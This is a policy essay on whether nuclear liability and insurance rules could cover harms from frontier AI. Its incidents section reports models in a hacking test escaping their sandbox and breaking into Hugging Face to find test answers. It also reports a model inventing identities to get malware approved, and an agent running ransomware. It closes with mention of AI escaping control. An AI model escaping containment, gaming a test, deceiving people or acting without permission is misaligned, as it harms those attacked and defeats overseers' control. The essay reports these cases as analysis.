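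**Developers might accept strict liability in return for a cap, as the nuclear industry did.** Suppose a catastrophe occurs for which strict liability without a cap would pay victims $42 billion. If victims have a 30% chance of proving negligence, today's uncapped negligence law would pay them $12.6 billion on average, while strict liability with a $20 billion cap would pay them $20 billion. The developer would also expect to pay more under the capped law, so it would have more reason to be careful. Victims would do better under today's law only if their chance of proving negligence were above about 48%. This is the best argument for a cap, but it holds only if strict liability without a cap is politically out of reach, since that would pay victims more.

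In 2025 Trout treated a cap as optional. He wrote that it would lower premiums but create some risk of carelessness, though he thought this risk would be small if the cap was high. Without a cap, his compulsory insurance would also fit with Friedman's plan. In the example, the insurer would pay $2 billion, the developer $40 billion and its rivals $58 billion, so victims would be fully compensated. The drawback would be the financial risk to the rivals, which might pass it on to their customers, leave the industry or lobby for a cap of their own.

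### Bills before Congress

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill that would let people sue AI developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. Customers who substantially changed or deliberately misused an AI system would count as developers. The draft would also strike down contracts that unreasonably limit liability, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when the firm wrote its summary.

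Senate leaders were negotiating a different approach in September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send auditors to test their products. This would check developers before an accident instead of making them pay afterwards. The package would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, which could block a state law based on the Future of Life Institute's bill. President Trump said the government already had adequate powers, which suggested he would not sign the package.

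On 30 September, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when others misuse those models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). This is nearly the opposite of Ball's proposal. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

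## Whether AI harms and AI insurance fit the nuclear model

Lawmakers designed nuclear liability rules for reactors. A reactor stays in one place, one company runs it, and American insurers have covered reactors for almost seventy years. Proposals to copy those rules for AI would have to work for models that can run in thousands of places at once, whose behavior several companies can influence, and which insurers have only just begun to cover.

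### How much AI insurance companies can buy

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates AI losses that insurance policies explicitly cover from those they exclude and those they may cover only because their wording doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this last kind of coverage silent cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, according to a July 2026 report by the AI insurer AIUC, summarized in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

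Insurers are now trying to remove AI coverage from their policies. In January 2026 the company that writes standard wording for US insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to CSIS. A review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counted 2,369 such exclusions filed in 49 states by the middle of the year.

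Insurers may not use all the permissions counted in these figures. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, one of the standard forms excludes injuries to people, while another leaves physical harm covered. After a catastrophe, most claims might be for deaths and damaged property, so the first form, if widely used, would leave many more victims without an insurer to pay them than the second would.

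Ordinary American home and business policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but reactor operators must buy a separate policy for them. No compulsory policy replaces the cover that AI exclusions remove. The specialist insurer Armilla offers up to $25 million of AI cover per customer, and AIUC and Munich Re offer up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. In 1957 private insurers offered $60 million per reactor, roughly $700 million at today's prices.

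| | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | $25–50 million from specialists; up to $300 million reported for OpenAI |
| Required by law | Yes | No |
| Payments from other companies | Up to $15.8 billion | None |
| Share of a $100 billion loss | 16% | 0.3%, with $300 million of cover |

An AI developer would also have to pay from its own assets, which could be much larger than its insurance. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own money.

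Anthropic warned in the filing for its 2026 share offering that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so they tend to describe the worst case. But the largest developers seem to want more cover than they can get. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says they would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells that much, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times.

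### Where these figures come from

Many of those who describe this shortage earn money from insurance. AIUC, Testudo, Armilla and Munich Re sell it, while Aon and Marsh arrange it for clients. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. CSIS doesn't sell insurance, but it takes some of its figures from companies that do.

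The best-known figure is AIUC's estimate that a severe AI event could cause about $100 billion in direct losses, and trillions more if insurers withdrew cover and businesses used less AI. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and an insurer would also need to know the probability of such an event to set a price. AIUC's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues that policies worth billions for ordinary AI failures are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but that weapons, infrastructure collapse and loss of control would need other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer or public money.

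*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, found that misinformation dominates reported AI incidents and that most AI lawsuits concern intellectual property. Insurers can use these cases to estimate the cost of a false statement or a copyright claim, but the cases are little help in estimating how likely an AI system is to help shut down a power grid. Nuclear insurers also had little evidence about the likelihood of a catastrophe when they set prices in 1957.

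Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen similarly thinks insurers can cover AI mistakes with a clear cause and limited losses, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He thinks it is much harder for them to cover failures that affect many organisations at once, losses with unclear responsibility, and extreme events with little history. A nuclear-style law for AI would mainly be for these harder cases.

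### One model with thousands of customers

Insurers rely on most of their customers not claiming at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each cover losses up to $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of losing the full amount in any year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and, if the losses are unrelated, will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

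Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that the model fails for all of them. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays $1 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. To be able to pay those claims, it needs about 50 times as much capital, and its investors will want a return on that capital every year.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reactors can share a weakness too, and three melted down together at Fukushima because they stood on the same coast. But every copy of a faulty AI model can fail in the same hour, whereas reactors in different places rarely fail on the same day, so operators can learn from one accident and repair the rest.

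An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays for any one model's failure. If the insurer in the example set that limit at $100 million, it would need much less capital, but its customers would receive only ten cents for each dollar lost. Insurance can therefore leave losses unpaid, as a liability cap can, even if the law sets no cap.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they would own. A captive may set money aside for claims, but unless it buys cover from other insurers, it doesn't increase the total the developer could pay.

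### Proving which model did the harm

After a reactor accident, there is seldom any doubt about which plant released the radioactivity or who ran it, so victims usually know whom to sue, although it is difficult to prove that the radiation caused a particular person's cancer. After an AI accident, victims might not know that AI was involved. For example, criminals might use a model to find a weakness in a hospital's software and write a program that exploits it. The hospital would see the damage and perhaps recover the program, but might never learn whether a model wrote it or which one.

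Even when the model is known, several companies may have affected what it did. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues write that it is unclear who bears the losses that AI agents cause, and that providers often disclaim liability. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the developer's is unsettled. The local company can blame the model, and the developer can blame the changes the local company made to it.

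The nuclear drafters used channelling to answer this kind of dispute. The law names one liable party in advance, so no one has to trace who contributed to the harm. Tran thinks choosing the liable party in AI might be practically infeasible, because responsibility is so diffuse and contributions are hard to trace. That is too pessimistic, because channelling removes the need for tracing, and the drafters faced the same uncertainty about who was responsible for faulty valves.

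Either choice still has drawbacks. If the law named the local company, a small start-up might owe far more than it could pay. If it named the developer, the start-up would have less reason to test its chatbot. Nuclear law avoids much of this problem because the company that runs a reactor also controls its maintenance, staff and security.

Copied models are harder to fit into the nuclear rules. A developer that hosts its own model can keep logs, refuse requests and switch the model off, but it loses this control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Unlike stolen uranium, a stolen model can be copied and run on many machines at once.

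Kierans and colleagues base their case for holding developers responsible for misuse partly on nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by outsiders if they fail to secure their plants. But a nuclear operator guards a single site and can usually tell when someone has broken in, while a developer that has published its model's weights can no longer control who gets them.

Logs could solve part of the problem for models that developers host, though there may be no records of what copied models did. A law could require developers to keep records of what their agents did and give those records to victims. If a developer refused, the law could let a court presume that its model caused the harm. Tran notes that legal scholars have already proposed using presumptions of this kind to shift the burden of proof to developers.

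### Three incidents under a nuclear-style rule

According to CSIS, none of the summer 2026 incidents did substantial real-world harm. They can still show whom a nuclear-style rule would hold liable.

**The Hugging Face break-in.** In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety guardrails switched off, in a supposedly sealed environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that contained them and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test, and moved through its systems for most of four days.

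OpenAI both trained and ran the models, so it would be liable whether the law held the developer or the operator responsible. Hugging Face would not have to prove that the test was careless. Under the treaties' version of channelling, Hugging Face could not sue the maker of the flawed software.

Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so the limits in OpenAI's customer contracts would not apply. It asked for a full log of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. Under strict liability, Hugging Face could recover losses it could prove, such as the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, but probably not the computing power for community defences. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would not apply, because the damage was far below $1 billion.

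In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. In one run, a model invented identities to persuade a person to approve a software update with hidden malware.

Suppose the update had spread and shut down a hospital. If the law followed nuclear practice, whoever ran the test would owe the damages as the operator, even though someone else developed the model. If the law made the developer liable instead, OpenAI or Anthropic would pay for a test it might not have designed. Better containment by the tester or better training by the developer could have prevented the harm, so either rule leaves one of them with less reason to be careful. They could agree by contract beforehand how to divide the cost, as nuclear treaties allow operators and suppliers to do.

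**Ransomware run by an agent.** In July the security company Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, an extortion attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish after a person picked the target. The criminals were the operator, and victims can rarely find such criminals or make them pay. A rule that made the developer liable would give victims someone with money to claim against, if they could identify the model.

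| Incident | If the law names whoever runs the model | If the law names the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| UK tests | Whoever ran the test | OpenAI or Anthropic |
| JADEPUFFER | The criminals | The developer of whichever model they used |

The choice makes no difference to Hugging Face, and after the UK tests, victims would have an identifiable organisation to sue under either rule. Naming the developer as the liable party would help victims mainly when criminals run the model, but it would place the heaviest burden on developers of open models, who have the least control over how people use them. A law could exempt these developers, but then victims of criminals using open models would again have nobody to sue.

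Ordinary insurance may not cover AI agents that act on their own. CSIS describes advice to corporate security chiefs to check how their cyber insurance policies define a "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not pay for what an agent did.

### Why cyber insurance did little for security

Supporters of compulsory AI insurance expect insurers to make developers more careful. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would do the same for computer security, and it brought experts together to discuss how to enlarge the market. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that it did little to make companies more secure. They give several reasons:

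- **Missing data.** Companies had to report stolen personal information but kept many other attacks quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, and a sudden rise in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.
- **Weak inspections.** Most insurers sent customers questionnaires instead of testing their systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used two-step logins and still have old accounts without them.
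- **Competition.** An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a rival that did not.
- **Secrecy.** Lawyers sometimes kept details of an attack out of the record because victims could use them in court. Insurers therefore didn't always learn which precautions had failed.

As a result, most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose a company could spend $500,000 a year on better security and reduce its expected insurance claims by $600,000. The spending is worthwhile for society, but if the premium stays the same, the company pays the $500,000 while the insurer keeps the $600,000 in savings.

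In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this pattern. Developers have few incentives to publicize their failures, experts disagree on which precautions work, and most insurers lack the staff to judge a model. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

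Developments in 2026 support part of this argument. Anthropic limits access to its most capable hacking model, so insurers can't examine it well enough to judge what it can do. Attackers now first exploit a software weakness about ten hours after its disclosure, down from more than two years in 2018, according to the broker Gallagher Re. An insurer that reviews a customer once a year can't keep up.

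The secrecy problem could also recur with AI. The investor David Sacks suggested enforcing a voluntary safety agreement through insurance: if a company's staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's executives against personal lawsuits. The risk of losing cover would give executives a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing it down.

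Nuclear insurers avoided some of these failures. They had only a few dozen sites to inspect, employed engineers, and faced little competition. Operators also had to report safety problems to the NRC whether or not an insurer asked. Frontier AI developers are also few, so an insurer could inspect each one thoroughly. The lesson from cyber insurance therefore applies more to the thousands of businesses that use AI than to the companies that train it.

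The argument also concerns insurers, so it doesn't show that liability itself has no effect. A developer with $300 million of cover and $40 billion of assets would pay most of a large claim itself, so it would have a reason to be careful even if its insurer never inspected it. The shortage of cover hurts victims when a company can't pay, but it also leaves little room for moral hazard.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rely mainly on rules that apply before anyone is hurt, such as compulsory reporting, audits and tests. They accept that regulators will also struggle to decide which precautions to require. A 2025 California law takes this approach by requiring large developers to report on risks. It caps fines for major incidents at $1 million, even if an incident kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A $1 million fine is 0.1% of $1 billion in damage, so nearly all of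 the financial deterrent would have to come from victims' lawsuits.

### What an AI treaty would need

An AI model's developer, servers, customers and victims can all be in different countries. Tran argues that liability rules which stop at national borders cannot deal with this, and that countries will probably need a mix of strict liability, channelling, shared funds and international insurance. Tran does not propose a particular institution, because rivalry between governments makes a binding agreement unlikely for now.

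An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear ones would have to settle the following terms:

| Term | What nuclear treaties chose | What makes it harder for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An accident that causes nuclear damage | Countries may disagree about what counts as an AI incident |
| Liable party | The operator | The developer and whoever runs the model may be different companies |
| Court | Normally one in the country of the accident | The accident may have no single location |
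| Minimum sum | €700 million under the revised Paris Convention | Reported cover for OpenAI is less than half of this |
| Shared fund | Contributions mostly according to reactor power | Very few countries have frontier developers |

The simplest rule would be to hear all claims in the developer's home country. One court could then divide a limited sum among all the victims, and the developer could not move the case by renting servers elsewhere. But most cases would go to courts in the United States or China, and victims everywhere else would have to trust a foreign court to rule against one of its country's most valuable companies.

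Tran warns that a high minimum sum could exclude poorer countries because their companies could not buy the insurance. A treaty could avoid this by applying the full sum only to the most capable models. The Paris Convention similarly sets lower sums for low-risk installations.

The fund would be the hardest term to negotiate. Suppose countries agreed to raise $20 billion, 90% of it in proportion to their developers' AI revenue and 10% in proportion to their United Nations contributions. If American developers earned 70% of the revenue and the United States paid 22% of the UN budget, its share would be about 65%, or $13 billion. A country with no developers that paid 1% of the UN budget would owe $20 million. This formula would come close to making those who create the risk pay for it, so the United States would have the most to lose by joining.

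The nuclear fund solved a milder version of this problem by limiting each country's share. The 30% limit on the US share would cut the American payment to $6 billion and shrink the fund to about $13 billion. An AI treaty without the United States and China would cover hardly any frontier developers. The nuclear record is discouraging, since China has joined none of the treaties and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation took 18 years to come into force. At that pace, an AI treaty adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2045.

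Countries without AI developers could still act through their markets. Almost all major oil ports refuse tankers that lack insurance for spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut Iran off from that insurance, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply, according to CSIS. A group of countries could refuse to buy from any AI developer unless it held a minimum amount of insurance and accepted their courts' judgments. This would work on companies that want customers in those countries, but it would not reach a copied model that anyone can download.

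### Foreign victims and future victims

People injured by the same faulty AI model could have very different chances of compensation depending on where they live. The European Union has extended its rules on defective products to software and AI, although it withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so a victim there usually has to prove negligence.

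They would still be better placed than the foreign victims of Chernobyl. A large developer has customers and income in many countries, and unlike the Soviet Union, it would risk its business in a country by refusing to appear before a court there. Being able to sue can still be of little use to an individual. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the case did not go ahead.

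Reactors and AI models also differ in where the victims of an accident would live. A reactor accident usually does most of its damage in the reactor's own country, so the government that sets the operator's liability is mostly protecting its own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If an American model sold worldwide harmed people everywhere in equal proportion, about 96% of the victims would live in other countries. The US government would then have less reason to set the developer's liability high, and a treaty would matter more than it does for reactors.

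Another possibility is a no-fault fund, like the international schemes that compensated people injured by vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, including in countries with weak courts. Tran objects that vaccines are a public good, whereas AI companies develop products mainly for profit, so public money would cover the losses while the companies kept the gains. Paying for the fund with a levy on developers would answer much of this objection.

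Future victims of AI harms would be in a weaker position than people who develop cancer after a nuclear accident. The revised Paris and Vienna treaties give those patients thirty years from the accident to claim, but some AI harms could take longer to appear. A developer might publish a model in 2027, and someone might use a copy to design a virus in 2060. A thirty-year limit that began with publication would have ended by then. If the limit began with the attack instead, victims could still sue, but they might not be able to collect because the developer might no longer exist.

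A fund that developers paid into from the start would still exist after those developers closed. An AI treaty would need the American rule that reserves money for late claims, since people harmed decades later cannot take part when the first claimants divide the money.

Tran adds slower harms, such as bias that changes a culture or damage to the environment. These fit the nuclear model worst, because they have no date from which a time limit could run and often no identifiable victim who could sue.

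### Losses that nobody could compensate

An article in the magazine Noema argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The damages would total $5 trillion at $5 million per death, the value the US Congressional Budget Office used for reactor accidents. That is 50 times the loss in AIUC's scenario and about 17,000 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

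Governments could still pay part of such a loss over many years, as Japan is doing on a much smaller scale. Doing so requires a state that can raise taxes, courts or officials that can decide claims, and survivors to receive the money. Chernobyl and Fukushima left all of these in place, so nuclear liability law has never had to work without them. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could destroy them, for example if a system escaped human control. Kierans and colleagues compare a reactor meltdown with an AI takeover, but accept that the sources and likelihood of a takeover are much less clear.

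If an AI disaster destroyed the courts and killed the claimants, neither capped nor unlimited liability could compensate the losses. The threat of a lawsuit could not deter the developer either, because it would know that nobody would be left to sue. Measures that take effect before the disaster could still make the developer more careful, such as a charge it pays in advance, a safety rule or a licence it might lose.
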